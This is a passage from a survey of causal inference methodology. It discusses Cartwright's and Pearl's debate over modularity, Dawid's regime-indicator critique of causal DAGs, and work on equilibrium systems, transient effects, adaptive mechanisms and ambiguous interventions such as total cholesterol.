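Cartwright also objects that surgery on a model does not show what a real policy will do. In her book, she raises this objection to one of Pearl's axioms, which says that forcing a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. Suppose bread would cost £1 this year in any case, and a government fixes the price at £1 by law. The axiom implies that the law has no effect, but bakers who expect it to last might stop investing in new ovens. Cartwright says planners can usually be sure that a policy will not be the "precise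 incision" that Pearl imagines.

Pearl grants that it is "a totally different question" whether a quantity defined by surgery corresponds to anything physically achievable. Answering it requires a formal description of the available interventions. He would break a policy with side-effects into several simple interventions. If a policy raises A by one and also gives B an extra push of one unit, C rises by 7 + 3 = 10. This works for side-effects the planner knows about, but Cartwright also warned of unforeseen changes.

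Besides the symbolic defence, Pearl claims that economic equations are mostly modular, because people make the decisions behind them and one can change what those people know. To test whether employers discriminate by gender, for example, one need only change what they believe about an applicant's gender. He writes that he has yet to see an economic system that is not modular in this sense. This is an empirical claim, and one well-chosen example does not establish it. Hoarding under price controls may be an exception.

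### The exchange of 2010

In 2010 the journal *Economics and Philosophy* published two reviews of Cartwright's book, Pearl's *Nancy Cartwright on Hunting Causes* and Steel's *Cartwright on Causality*, with a reply by Cartwright. She defended causal pluralism, the view that different kinds of causal systems call for different models and methods. She wrote that Pearl's methods suit systems "whose causal laws can be represented as Pearl represents them", but denied that these are the only kind, or uncontroversially the most typical.

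In *An Open Letter from Judea Pearl to Nancy Cartwright concerning "Causal Pluralism"* (2010), Pearl called himself a "mono-theist" about causation. He claimed that structural causal models can formulate and answer every question about cause and effect, and asked Cartwright for one counterexample, preferably with no more than ten variables. He wanted the example to state a person's assumptions about the world, their data and what they want to find out. If she produced one, he promised to help her convert others to pluralism.

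In the toaster example, an engineer assumes that the lever moves the rack and breaks the circuit, has data on thousands of intact toasters, and wants to know whether the circuit will break if a slice of bread jams the rack. A graph with only the lever, the rack and the circuit gives the wrong answer, because in that graph setting the rack to "still" has no effect on the lever. If the engineer adds a variable for the jam, with an arrow to the lever, a structural causal model correctly predicts that the circuit will stay closed.

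Pearl could therefore fairly say that his framework handles the case. But the engineer has to know about the bolt to draw the extra arrow, and if no rack has ever jammed, the data won't show that the arrow is needed. In 2001 Cartwright asked for "strong reassurance" that the method behind a causal judgement suits the case at hand before anyone relies heavily on that judgement. An engineer who has only the three-variable graph lacks that reassurance, even though a better model exists.

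## Dawid's critique of causal graphs, 2002 to 2010

Cartwright wanted reassurance that a causal method suits the system at hand. In the same decade, Philip Dawid tried to get researchers to write down exactly which assumptions would need that reassurance. His 2002 paper *Influence Diagrams for Causal Modelling and Inference* represents interventions as separate nodes in a graph. Dawid's *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), which came out of a 2008 workshop on causality, criticises the use of graphs to draw causal conclusions from purely observational data. He argues that this practice needs more justification than it typically receives, and that researchers should state the justification openly.

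Dawid's premise is that logic alone does not connect how a system behaves when left undisturbed with how it behaves when someone intervenes. A person could watch a set mousetrap for a year without learning what happens when a finger touches the plate. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), which uses the method of the 2002 paper, recommends that researchers generally draw a separate graph for each regime. To reason from one regime to another, they need a common graph that shows what they assume stays the same.

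### Reading causes into arrows

A DAG can be useful even if nobody reads its arrows as causes. Dawid and Evett drew one for the evidence in a criminal trial. It implies, for example, that if we already know how many offenders there were and whether fibres from the crime scene came from the suspect's jumper, measurements of those fibres give no further information about whose blood was on the jumper.

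To read independences like this one off a graph, Dawid uses a procedure called moralisation:

1. Keep only the variables in the question and everything upstream of them.
2. If two variables both have arrows into a third but no arrow between them, join them with a line. (The name is a joke about marrying the parents.)
3. Remove all the arrowheads.
4. Look for a path between the two variables of interest that avoids everything already known. If there is none, they are independent given what is known.

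The results always agree with the rule about blocked paths in Pearl's back-door criterion.

Now let X, Y and Z stand for whether Ann, Bob and Carol have flu. Ann and Carol never meet, but both see Bob. Suppose the data show that, for anyone who knows whether Bob is ill, news about Ann has no further bearing on Carol. Three graphs fit:

- X → Y → Z (Ann infects Bob, who infects Carol)
- X ← Y ← Z (Carol infects Bob, who infects Ann)
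- X ← Y → Z (Bob infects both)

Moralisation turns all three into the same undirected graph, X — Y — Z, so they imply the same single independence. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. But vaccinating Ann would also protect Bob and Carol if the first graph described the infections correctly, and would protect only Ann if either of the others did.

A fourth graph, X → Y ← Z, is not equivalent to these. Step 2 joins Ann to Carol, so they are no longer independent once Bob's condition is known. In general, two DAGs are Markov equivalent if they have the same connections and the same "immoralities", which are places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet.

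Dawid compares the arrows to construction lines in an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the finished house. Reading them as causes without further argument is an error he calls reification, which means mistaking a feature of the representation for a feature of the world. He thinks this error underlies much of "causal discovery", in which researchers look for independences in observational data, draw a DAG that represents them and then interpret the DAG causally.

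The charge is fair against anyone who takes the last step without noticing it. But many researchers state the assumptions that connect independence with causation, such as the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, and Dawid asks them why these assumptions should be appropriate.

It is also not enough to declare that an arrow means "direct cause". To check such a graph against the world, researchers need a definition of "direct cause" that doesn't refer to the graph, and Dawid knows of almost no work that tries to provide one. He prefers to start from interventions. By his definition, A has a causal effect on B if the distribution of B depends on the value to which someone sets A.

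### Three properties and 75 comparisons

Pearl's reading of a DAG is also based on interventions, and Dawid regards it as perfectly clear. He attributes three properties to a DAG that someone reads in this way, which he calls a Pearlian DAG:

- Locality: setting a variable does not affect anything that is not downstream of it.
- The Markov condition under every regime: the independences in the graph hold whichever variables someone has set.
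- Modularity: the distribution of each variable given its parents is the same whichever other variables someone has set.

Locality follows from the other two. In the pavement example, the season affects the rain and the sprinkler, both of which affect whether the pavement is wet. Suppose someone holds the sprinkler on, and let P* again stand for probabilities during the intervention. By the Markov condition, the season and the rain have the joint distribution

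P*(season, rain) = P*(season) × P*(rain | season)

By modularity, both factors are the same as when nobody touches the sprinkler:

P*(season, rain) = P(season) × P(rain | season) = P(season, rain)

The argument works for any DAG because nothing upstream of the rain can be downstream of the sprinkler. If something were, the rain would be downstream of the sprinkler too. The sprinkler therefore never appears in the factors for the variables it is not supposed to affect.

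Modularity alone does not guarantee locality. A graph might contain a lever and two lamps, with no arrows between any of them. Each lamp is lit half the time, independently of the other. If pulling the lever makes the lamps turn on and off together but leaves each lit half the time, modularity holds. Locality fails, however, because the lever has changed how often both lamps are lit at once. The Markov condition rules this out because it requires the lamps to remain independent after someone pulls the lever.

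One of Dawid's examples shows how much the causal reading adds. It is a graph of five variables, in which A and B have arrows into C, and C and D have arrows into E. If we read it only as a statement about probabilities, it amounts to three claims:

- A and B are independent.
- D is independent of A, B and C together.
- E is independent of A and B, given C and D.

For each variable, modularity adds a comparison between regimes for every nonempty set of other variables that someone might intervene on. With five variables, each has four others, which form 15 such sets, so there are 5 × 15 = 75 comparisons.

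A researcher does not need a separate reason to accept each of the 75 comparisons. An engineer who knows that five pumps run on separate circuits can accept all 75 for that one reason. But a single side effect can also make many of them false. If setting A always disturbs the mechanism for E, eight of the fifteen comparisons for E fail, because eight of the sets contain A.

Dawid objects that the same drawing of five nodes and four arrows could represent either three claims about one regime or a theory of every possible intervention, and a reader may not know which the author meant. He warns especially against drawing a DAG for the first purpose and then slipping into using it for the second.

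### Recording how a value came about

Dawid's alternative is to include the regimes in the notation. For a variable X, he introduces a regime indicator, F_X, which can take any value that X can take, plus one more, written ∅ and called "idle". Suppose that X is 1 for people who take aspirin for a headache and 0 for those who do not:

- F_X = ∅ means that people decide for themselves.
- F_X = 1 means that someone makes everyone take aspirin.
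- F_X = 0 means that someone makes everyone go without.

X records which value occurred, and F_X records how it came about. X is certain to be 1 when F_X is 1, but is random when F_X is idle. F_X is never random, because it only specifies which probability distribution applies, like a parameter in an ordinary statistical model.

The symbol ⊥ stands for "is independent of", and a vertical bar for "given". If Y is the time the headache lasts, one can write

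Y ⊥ F_X | X

This means that, once we know whether a person took aspirin, knowing whether they chose to take it doesn't help predict how long their headache will last. The headaches of people who chose aspirin then last as long, on average, as those of people who had to take it. Dawid calls this property ignorability, or "no confounding", and says it is rarely justifiable. In the aspirin case, it would fail if people took the tablets only for really bad headaches.

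A statement of this kind is called an extended conditional independence because it includes a variable that is not random, which ordinary probability theory does not allow for. The usual rules for combining independence statements still apply, as long as no indicator appears on the left-hand side. "The probability that F_X is idle, given a short headache" has no meaning, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the regimes. *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015) later supplied a rigorous theory of these previously informal statements, which justified using graphs that contain indicators.

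The notation separates assumptions that are easy to run together. In the hospital example from the section on Pearl, X is treatment, Y is recovery and Z is severity:

- Y ⊥ F_X | X is false. Of the patients who choose treatment, 58% recover, but 70% would recover if the hospital treated everyone.
- Z ⊥ F_X is true, because half the patients are severe cases in either regime.
- Y ⊥ F_X | (X, Z) is also true, because equally ill patients respond alike whoever made the decision.

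In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, Dawid (2014) derives the back-door formula from the last two statements alone, without drawing a graph. If the treatment is the exercise course, which does nothing for patients ordered to take it, Z ⊥ F_X remains true but Y ⊥ F_X | (X, Z) is false. A critic can therefore reject a single assumption instead of the whole model.

Dawid restates Pearl's do-calculus in the same way. Rule 2, for example, lets a researcher replace doing Z with seeing Z. Dawid's condition for it is that Y is independent of F_Z given Z, any variables set by intervention, and any other observed variables. The rule then follows directly from the definition of conditional independence. Pearl checks the condition on a graph that he assumes to be modular throughout. In Dawid's version, a researcher has to justify only this one condition, and can use the rule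 even if other mechanisms in the system are not modular.

### Augmented graphs

An augmented DAG contains regime indicators as nodes alongside the ordinary variables. Each indicator has a single arrow, which points to the variable it controls. Pearl had already used extra variables for interventions in 1993, and Dawid says that his own diagrams develop an idea of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines.

For aspirin and headaches, the graph

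F_X → X → Y

expresses ignorability. Moralisation turns it into F_X — X — Y, in which every path from the indicator to the headache passes through X, so Y ⊥ F_X | X. If we reverse the second arrow, we get

F_X → X ← Y

To check whether Y is independent of F_X, we first remove X, because it is not an ancestor of either. This leaves no path between them, so Y ⊥ F_X. The headache therefore has the same distribution whatever anyone does about aspirin. Without F_X the two graphs would be Markov equivalent, but with it they express different assumptions.

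In the flu example, an indicator for Ann distinguishes the graph in which she infects Bob from the other two, but not those two from each other. This matches what an experiment on Ann could reveal. If vaccinating her has no effect on Bob, he may have infected both women, or Carol may have infected him. A researcher would have to intervene on Bob or Carol to find out which.

Dawid's augmented DAGs do not directly show independences that arise only under intervention. For example, if someone holds the sprinkler on, it no longer depends on the season, but the arrow from season to sprinkler is still in the graph. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* therefore removes such arrows before checking independences in a regime where someone has set the variable. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) reformulates the diagrams to include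 these independences.

### Four statements about an instrument

Dawid's longer example is a problem with an instrumental variable, or instrument, which researchers use when they cannot measure a common cause of a treatment and its outcome. The following case has the same structure. A city raffles gym vouchers (Z), which lead some people to take regular exercise (X). Exercise affects blood pressure (Y). General health (U), which nobody has measured, affects both exercise and blood pressure. The graph has arrows from Z to X, from X to Y, and from U to both X and Y. Dawid adds one indicator, F_X, for an intervention on exercise. The augmented graph then represents four statements:

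| In symbols | In words | Causal content |
|---|---|---|
| U ⊥ Z | Voucher winners are no healthier or less healthy than other people. | No |
| Y ⊥ Z \| (U, X) | Among people with the same health and exercise habits, winners and losers have similar blood pressure. | No |
| (U, Z) ⊥ F_X | Making people exercise, or stopping them, changes neither their general health nor who has a voucher. | Yes |
| Y ⊥ F_X \| (Z, U, X) | For people with the same health, voucher status and exercise habits, blood pressure does not depend on whether they chose to exercise. | Yes |

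The statements without F_X describe each regime separately, while those with F_X mean that something is the same in different regimes. Dawid remarks that researchers rarely state the second kind so explicitly, although most analyses of instruments depend on them.

Suppose that winning a voucher in a raffle raises the share of people who exercise by 20 percentage points and lowers average blood pressure by 1 point. If exercise has the same effect on everyone, it must lower blood pressure by 5 points. A health minister might then expect compulsory exercise to lower the blood pressure of everyone who had been inactive by 5 points. That expectation relies on Y ⊥ F_X | (Z, U, X). If people exercise half-heartedly when forced to, the estimate from the raffle is still 5 points, but the minister's programme will lower blood pressure by less.

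Dawid's graph has no indicators for health or vouchers, so it leaves open what would happen if someone intervened on either. If we count as before, it involves three comparisons between regimes, one each for health, vouchers and blood pressure when someone sets exercise. A Pearlian DAG with the same four variables and four arrows would involve 4 × 7 = 28 comparisons. Some of these would require someone to set people's general health, which is hard even to imagine doing directly.

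The arrow from voucher to exercise need not mean that vouchers cause exercise. Suppose the researchers had instead recorded ownership of running shoes, and an advertising campaign had led people, regardless of their health, both to buy shoes and to exercise. The graph would then have arrows from the campaign to shoes and to exercise, but none between shoes and exercise. Dawid shows that a graph of this form implies exactly the same four statements about the variables other than the campaign. He contrasts this with the informal reading used by the epidemiologists Hernán and Robins, in which the two graphs represent different causal claims. Hernán and Robins also conclude that an instrument need not affect the treatment.

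### Pearl's graphs written out in full

To turn a Pearlian DAG into an augmented one, we add an indicator to every variable. For C in the five-variable example, moralisation then gives

C ⊥ (D, F_A, F_B, F_D, F_E) | (A, B, F_C)

If F_C is idle, meaning nobody has set C, the formula means that anyone who knows A and B learns nothing more about C from D, or from whether someone set A, B, D or E. If someone has set C, its value is certain and the formula is trivially true. Five statements like this, one for each variable, contain all three independences and all 75 comparisons.

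Pearl's graph is therefore shorthand for the augmented graph, which includes the assumptions he states in words. In the augmented graph, every arrow has causal meaning, because reversing it would create or remove an immorality involving an indicator. No two augmented graphs of this type are Markov equivalent.

The translation also shows that Dawid does not dispute Pearl's mathematics. Pearl states modularity explicitly in his definition of a causal Bayesian network, so a careful reader of his book knows what the graph means. The danger arises when researchers present a graph without that definition. Dawid adds that routinely drawing an indicator on every variable would be no improvement, since it has the same effect as reading the graph as Pearl does. Researchers have to decide, for each indicator, whether they can defend what it implies.

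### Modularity without a DAG

Some relations stay the same under intervention even though no DAG can express this. Dawid's examples in *Beware of the DAG!* are an ideal gas and the relation between price and demand.

A cylinder holds a fixed amount of gas beneath a piston. Its pressure is 1 atmosphere and its temperature is 300 kelvin (27 °C). What happens when someone halves the volume depends on how they move the piston. If they push it slowly, heat escapes through the walls and the temperature stays the same. If they push it quickly, the heat has no time to escape. For air, the results are:

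| Movement of the piston | What stays constant | Pressure afterwards | Temperature afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | pressure × volume | 2 atmospheres | 300 K |
| Fast | pressure × volume^1.4 | 2.64 atmospheres | 396 K |
| Any | pressure × volume / temperature | varies | varies |

The relation "pressure × volume is constant" is modular for slow movements of a piston, and an engineer who has only ever moved the piston slowly could take it to be modular in general. Fast movements require a different relation between the same two variables, and a relation that holds for both kinds of movement must also include temperature. A claim that a relation is modular must therefore specify for which interventions. Haavelmo made a similar point when he measured an equation's autonomy by the range of circumstances in which it would still hold.

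The law in the last row is stable under intervention but has no direction. It holds whether someone moves the piston, puts weights on it or heats the gas. No DAG on pressure, volume and temperature can express this, because every DAG has at least one variable without outgoing arrows. On Pearl's reading, setting that variable would leave the other two unchanged, which would make the law false. In a real cylinder, changing any one of the three changes at least one of the others.

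Price and demand can behave in the same way. Suppose buyers at a market will take 100 − 2p crates of apples at a price of £p. If a seller fixes the price at £30, buyers take 40 crates. If the seller instead brings 40 crates and auctions them, the price settles at £30. The same relation holds whether the seller sets the price or the quantity. But a graph with an arrow from price to quantity implies that fixing the quantity would not affect the price, and the reverse arrow implies that fixing the price would not affect the quantity.

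A defender of DAGs could draw one graph for the fixed price and another for the auction. Each would be correct for its own regime, but neither would include the most useful fact, that the buyers behave the same way in both. A larger graph, with variables for what each buyer is willing to pay and for the seller's method of sale, might represent this fact. Dawid's examples therefore show a limit on what a DAG can express about a given set of variables, but they do not show that a richer model would fail too. Later research on equilibrium systems examines relations of this kind in more detail.

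Extended conditional independence does not have this limitation. Let K stand for pressure × volume / temperature, and let F record what someone does to the cylinder. The gas law then implies K ⊥ F. This statement has no arrows and does not single out one variable as the effect of the others.

In *Causal learning without DAGs*, a paper from the same workshop, Duvenaud, Eaton and colleagues (2010) gave further evidence that prediction across regimes does not require a DAG. They tested how well different methods predicted the effects of interventions in unseen data. On synthetic and biological data, some models without a DAG did as well as DAG-based methods or better. This supports Dawid's view that causal prediction and DAGs are separate matters, though a DAG-based method can predict badly for many reasons besides a failure of modularity.

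### What Dawid claims about modularity

Dawid values modularity because it lets researchers learn about interventions from observation, by carrying a distribution over unchanged from one regime to another. He calls this "a useful pragmatic take on a slippery philosophical concept". Unlike Cartwright, he does not argue that causal systems usually lack modularity.

Dawid does not treat modularity as part of the meaning of causation either. His definition of a causal effect refers only to what happens when someone sets a variable to different values, and makes no comparison with the undisturbed system. The compulsory exercise course therefore has a well-defined effect of zero, because half the patients recover whether or not the course is imposed. Modularity fails in that example, so the prediction from observational data is wrong, but the causal claim still holds.

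In principle, researchers can use data to test whether a particular distribution is the same in two regimes. For example, a hospital could assign treatment to patients at random and compare their recovery rate with that of similar patients who chose it. Researchers with only observational data must argue on other grounds that the distribution is the same.

This applies to distributions. The version of modularity for structural equations is a stronger assumption, and no experiment could test the extra part. As in the hospital example, different equations can fit the same distributions. Aspirin might shorten every headache by 20 minutes, or it might shorten some by more and lengthen others. Both possibilities can give the same results in every trial, because nobody can both take aspirin and go without it for the same headache.

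Dawid divides causal conclusions into "sheep", which depend only on distributions that data can reveal, and "goats", which do not. Any figure for the share of headaches that aspirin lengthens is a goat. He would leave the equations out when predicting the effects of interventions, since they add nothing to the distributions. This removes an assumption that nobody could check, but also gives up Pearl's method for answering counterfactual questions about individuals. Dawid accepts that such questions need more than distributions, and says that in most cases the data can only narrow the answer to a range.

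His demand for piece-by-piece justification is easiest to follow in the case of a doctor who prescribes a treatment after judging each patient's general health. To estimate its effect from the doctor's records, a researcher needs the two invariances behind back-door adjustment, and the reasons for them are different:

- The distribution of health is the same whoever decides on the treatment. Health at the time of the decision cannot depend on what the decision turns out to be, so it is the same whether someone imposes the treatment or withholds it. It is often also the same in the doctor's records, but not always. A new policy might apply to people who would never have visited this doctor.
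- Patients with the same health respond in the same way to a treatment that the doctor chose and to one that someone imposed. This is plausible if the doctor had nothing else to go on and the treatment is a pill. It is much less plausible for a course of exercises that depends on the patient's effort.

If the doctor had decided whom to treat by tossing a coin, the researcher would not need to measure health, because the treated and untreated patients would be alike on average. But tossing a coin would not ensure that ordering people to exercise has the same effect as their choosing to exercise.

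Researchers who follow this advice have to write down more assumptions than those who draw a Pearlian DAG. The notation makes each assumption explicit, so someone who knows the clinic can dispute it, but the assumptions still need support. Dawid (2021) tried to supply that support in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, and Pearl (2022) then compared Dawid's approach with his own in *Causation and decision*.

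## Systems in which one variable cannot be changed alone, 1994 to 2026

Dawid wants researchers to explain why each variable's mechanism would stay the same after an intervention on another variable. In some systems they may find no such reason, because changing one variable also disturbs the mechanisms behind others. This can happen when an intervention upsets a balance that feedback has produced, or when variables overlap by definition, as a total does with its parts. In both cases, researchers have tried to restore modularity by describing the system or the intervention in more detail.

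### A bathtub in balance

In 1994 the computer scientist Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon applied Simon's causal ordering to a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. In a simplified version, 6 litres of water run in each minute, the pressure at the drain is twice the depth, and the outflow equals the pressure. At a depth of 2, only 4 litres drain away each minute, so the water rises. At a depth of 5, 10 litres drain away and the water falls. It settles at a depth of 3, with pressure and outflow both at 6. Three equations describe the settled tub:

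- Outflow = 6 (as much water leaves as enters)
- Outflow = pressure
- Pressure = 2 × depth

Only the first equation can be solved on its own. It gives the outflow, the second then gives the pressure, and the third gives the depth. In Simon's ordering, outflow therefore causes pressure, and pressure causes depth.

This ordering gives correct answers to some questions, although it looks backwards. Suppose someone partly blocks the drain, so that the outflow is only half the pressure. The water rises until the outflow returns to 6 litres a minute, as the ordering implies, with a pressure of 12 and a depth of 6. In *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, the mathematician Joris Mooij (2026) imagines moving bathtubs to Mars, where gravity is about 38% of Earth's. The pressure and outflow would still settle at 6, but the depth would settle at about 7.9.

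Now suppose someone sets the depth to 4. Depth has no effects in this ordering, so Pearl's method replaces the third equation with "depth = 4" and leaves pressure and outflow at 6. But if a person holds the water at 4 by topping it up from a hose, the pressure and outflow both rise to 8, with the hose supplying the extra 2 litres a minute. The method therefore gets both values wrong, even though all three equations were true of the settled tub. It deleted the third equation, but the hose made the first one false, because the outflow no longer matches the tap.

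### Settling first or intervening first

While the water is still rising or falling, the causal order is the familiar one. Depth determines pressure, pressure determines outflow, and the difference between inflow and outflow determines how fast the depth changes. If someone sets the depth to 4 in this dynamic model and holds it there, pressure and outflow are both 8, which is correct. The answer therefore depends on the order of two steps:

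- Intervene on the dynamic model, then let it settle: pressure 8, outflow 8.
- Let the dynamic model settle, then intervene on the resulting equations: pressure 6, outflow 6.

The computer scientist Denver Dash showed that this problem is general. In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models* (2003), Dash treated setting a variable and letting a system settle as two operations on a model, and asked whether their order changes the result. Dash returned to the subject in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium* (2005).

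In *Intervening and Letting Go*, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger explains that when a variable regulates itself through other variables, intervening on it before the system reaches equilibrium can give a different result from intervening afterward. In a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, the water's depth affects its own rate of change only through pressure and outflow. Holding the depth fixed breaks the loop that brings the outflow into line with the flow from the tap. The temperature of a cup of coffee, by contrast, directly affects how fast it cools, so the result is the same in either order.

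The difference matters when learning a causal graph from data on settled systems. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) reports that Dash simulated the bathtub until it settled and then ran a standard algorithm that infers a graph from independences. Dash took the result to be the causal graph, but Blom and Mooij argue that it has no straightforward causal interpretation. The data do not reveal the problem, because they can satisfy the causal Markov condition. In Mooij's model of settled tubs, for instance, depth and outflow are independent given the pressure, as a chain from outflow through pressure to depth implies.

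### Three ways to set the depth

Mooij argues that "set the depth to 4" is an incomplete instruction, because someone could carry it out in at least three ways. Each replaces a different equation and keeps the other two. (The hose here stands in for Mooij's overflowing tub.)

| Way of setting the depth to 4 | Equation replaced | Pressure | Outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top up the water from a hose | outflow = 6 | 8 | 8 |
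| Disable the drain and send the tap water straight to the outflow pipe | outflow = pressure | 8 | 6 |
| Seal a completely full tub with a lid at height 4 | pressure = 2 × depth | 6 | 6 |

The prediction that failed for the hose is correct for the lid, because in a sealed tub the pressure at the drain no longer depends on the depth. It is whatever pressure pushes out 6 litres a minute. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) had shown that settling and intervening do give the same result in either order if the intervention replaces the equation that Simon's procedure pairs with the variable, as fitting the lid does for depth.

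Mooij therefore writes an intervention as a variable, a value and the equation to replace. Modularity then holds for the equations, since each procedure in the table leaves two of the three intact. The bathtub instead violates Pearl's assumption that every variable has its own equation. The notation also shows which interventions cannot succeed. Three variables and three equations make nine pairings, of which only six have a solution. For example, if someone replaces the drain with a pump that removes exactly 4 litres a minute, the tub never settles, because 6 litres a minute still run in.

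Describing the intervention more precisely is therefore enough to restore modularity here, without any new variables. But the model can no longer be used to predict what happens when we know only that the depth will be 4. A researcher who knows the graph but not the exact equations also can no longer infer what happens with the hose from settled tubs. Mooij adds a variable for the regime, much like Dawid's regime indicator, and finds that the combined graph implies no useful invariance between the two regimes. It does imply that the distribution of outflow given pressure is the same in tubs that overflow at different heights.

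### Equations that hold only under some interventions

Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, had earlier proposed causal constraints models, in which each equation has a list of the interventions under which it holds. In one of their examples, supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. For the bathtub, a modeller could specify that the outflow equals 6 unless someone sets the depth, and that the other two equations hold even then. Setting the depth to 4 then correctly gives 8 and 8 for the hose. But the modeller has to know about the hose in advance, and the same list would give the wrong answer for the lid.

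Blom and colleagues had a stronger reason for proposing these models. They proved that for some systems at equilibrium, no structural causal model of the chosen variables is correct under every intervention. Their example is a reaction in which an enzyme binds to a substance, turns it into a product and becomes free again. The substance flows in at a constant rate, and at equilibrium the bound enzyme must convert it at the same rate, which fixes the amount of bound enzyme at, say, 4 units. If the reaction starts with 10 units of enzyme, 6 are therefore free at equilibrium, and if it starts with 20, 16 are free.

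A correct model must therefore take account of the starting amount. But the structural equations cannot include it. The four quantities are incoming substance, free enzyme, bound enzyme and product. If an experimenter holds any three fixed and the fourth settles, its level depends only on those three and the reaction rates, and its structural equation must give that level. Together, the four equations allow either 6 or 16 units of free enzyme and do not determine which will occur. A constraints model solves this by adding "free enzyme + bound enzyme = starting amount", which holds unless someone sets the level of free or bound enzyme.

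Blom and colleagues also show that an ordinary structural causal model works if it omits the bound enzyme as a variable. Here a *coarser* choice of variables restores modularity, but the model can no longer predict the effect of setting the amount of bound enzyme.

Constraints models lack the intuitive graphs of structural causal models, and they can be as long as the list of interventions they describe. Blom and colleagues prove that a constraints model always exists by writing a separate constraint for every set of variables that someone might fix. Such a model lists the result of each intervention without deriving it from a few stable mechanisms, so it loses the economy that Pearl valued in modularity. But Blom and colleagues also show how to construct shorter models from differential equations, including one for the enzyme reaction.

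### A defence of equilibrium models

Dash treated the bathtub problem as a reason not to rely on causal models of settled systems. The argument uses what Dash and Marek Druzdzel had called the manipulation postulate, that intervening on a variable should at most remove the arrows into it. Holding the water at 4 violates this by creating new arrows from depth to pressure and from pressure to outflow.

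Weinberger thinks the postulate arbitrarily favours one kind of action. His own example is a gas under a piston that someone can fix with a pin or leave free to move, but the argument also applies to the bathtub. A model of the tub with the hose has the equations "depth = 4", "pressure = 2 × depth" and "outflow = pressure". It correctly predicts what happens if someone holds the water at 5 instead, but it can't predict that the depth will fall back to 3 if someone removes the hose. The settled-tub model fails when someone fixes the depth. Only fixing a variable counts as an intervention, so the postulate rules out only the settled-tub model.

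Weinberger also denies that the two operations *should* give the same result in either order. Pouring in one bucket of water disturbs the tub only until it returns to its old balance, but a hose that holds the depth at 4 creates a new balance. He sees no reason why the causal relations in the two balances should match.

This is a good defence of the settled-tub model as a description. The model correctly predicts the effects of a different drain or weaker gravity. But Weinberger concedes that such a model does not show which variables people must leave alone for its predictions to hold. Someone who learned the graph from data on settled tubs could not tell that depth is one of them. The dynamic model covers both holding the depth fixed and releasing it, but requires knowing how the system changes when it is out of balance.

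### Temporary and lasting changes

Another way to restore modularity is to use a separate variable for the depth at each minute. Pouring in a bucket then sets only one of them, and the later equations stay the same. The graph has no loops, because each minute's depth depends only on earlier values and the tap.

Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, argue that such graphs still cannot show that an effect fades. In their model of a tumour, a treatment at time 10 removes about 60% of one type of cell. This returns the tumour to its size at time 0, and it then regrows along the same curve, ten units of time behind. The treatment's effect on the tumour's size is large at time 15 but almost zero much later. The graph does not show this change because it has arrows from the treatment to the tumour at every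 later time. It also violates faithfulness, since the treatment and the tumour's eventual size are independent despite the arrows between them.

Steele and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions on a system's state from interventions on its dynamics. Killing some of the cells changes the state, whereas a drug that permanently slowed their growth would change the dynamics. In the bathtub, the bucket changes the state and a partly blocked drain changes the dynamics. The drain affects the outflow at every minute, but the graph with one variable per minute has no single variable for it. To ask about a lasting change, the modeller has to add the drain's size as a variable.

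### Systems that adapt

A mechanism may also change because the system responds to an intervention. *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta's doctoral thesis (2026), separates two assumptions that researchers often combine. Modularity, as Beretta defines it, means that mechanisms do not interact with one another. Interventional invariance means that an intervention leaves every untargeted mechanism unchanged. The immune system can violate modularity even without an intervention, because exposure to a virus changes how it responds next time. A virus that evolves to evade a vaccine violates interventional invariance.

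Suppose a vaccine prevents 90% of infections with the current strain of a virus but only 30% with a rare new one. A trial run while nearly all infections come from the current strain finds about 90% protection. If mass vaccination then helps the new strain spread until it accounts for half of all exposures, average protection falls to 60%. Adding the strain as a variable restores a stable mechanism, because protection given the strain is still 90% or 30%. But the health ministry now needs to know how vaccination changes the mix of strains, which data from before the campaign cannot show. Lucas's inflation example has the same problem. The ministry also cannot use the larger model to calculate a single figure for the vaccine's protection without a forecast of the mix of strains.

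Beretta recommends a similar remedy for mechanisms that seem to drift over time. For example, the relation between greenhouse gas emissions and temperature might seem to change from one period to another because the model leaves out natural influences. Including them could make the mechanisms stable again, but Beretta notes that this is often hard in practice.

Another of Beretta's examples is a competition that selects the ten best candidates. If every candidate's score rises by five points, the same ten still win, but a model that relates each candidate's result only to their own score would predict more winners. A graph with arrows from every candidate's score to every candidate's result would give the right answer, so Beretta goes too far in concluding that structural causal models cannot adequately represent such a competition. Even with that graph, however, predicting what five more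 points would do for one candidate requires knowing the other candidates' scores.

### Total cholesterol

Variables can be inseparable even in a system without feedback. In 2004 Spirtes and Scheines gave the example of total cholesterol. In a simple version, the total is the sum of LDL, which builds up plaque in the arteries, and HDL, which helps clear LDL out of them.

Suppose that a patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, which makes a total of 180, and a 10% risk of heart disease. Each extra unit of LDL raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 0.2. A doctor could raise the total to 200 in several ways:

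| LDL | HDL | Total | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 200 | 12% |
| 130 | 70 | 200 | 6% |
| 140 | 60 | 200 | 9% |

Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no single effect, and Spirtes and Scheines call such an intervention ambiguous. The probability of heart disease *given* a total of 200 is well defined in observational data. It is 9% if half the people with this total have the first combination in the table and half have the second. But this figure depends on how LDL and HDL vary in that population, so it would mislead a doctor whose drug raises only one of them.

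Modeling LDL and HDL instead of total cholesterol works well here, because each can have its own mechanism and each combination has one effect. However, researchers cannot use this model to answer a question about the total until they specify the components, and they cannot easily use a study that recorded only the total.

### Models with explicit constraints

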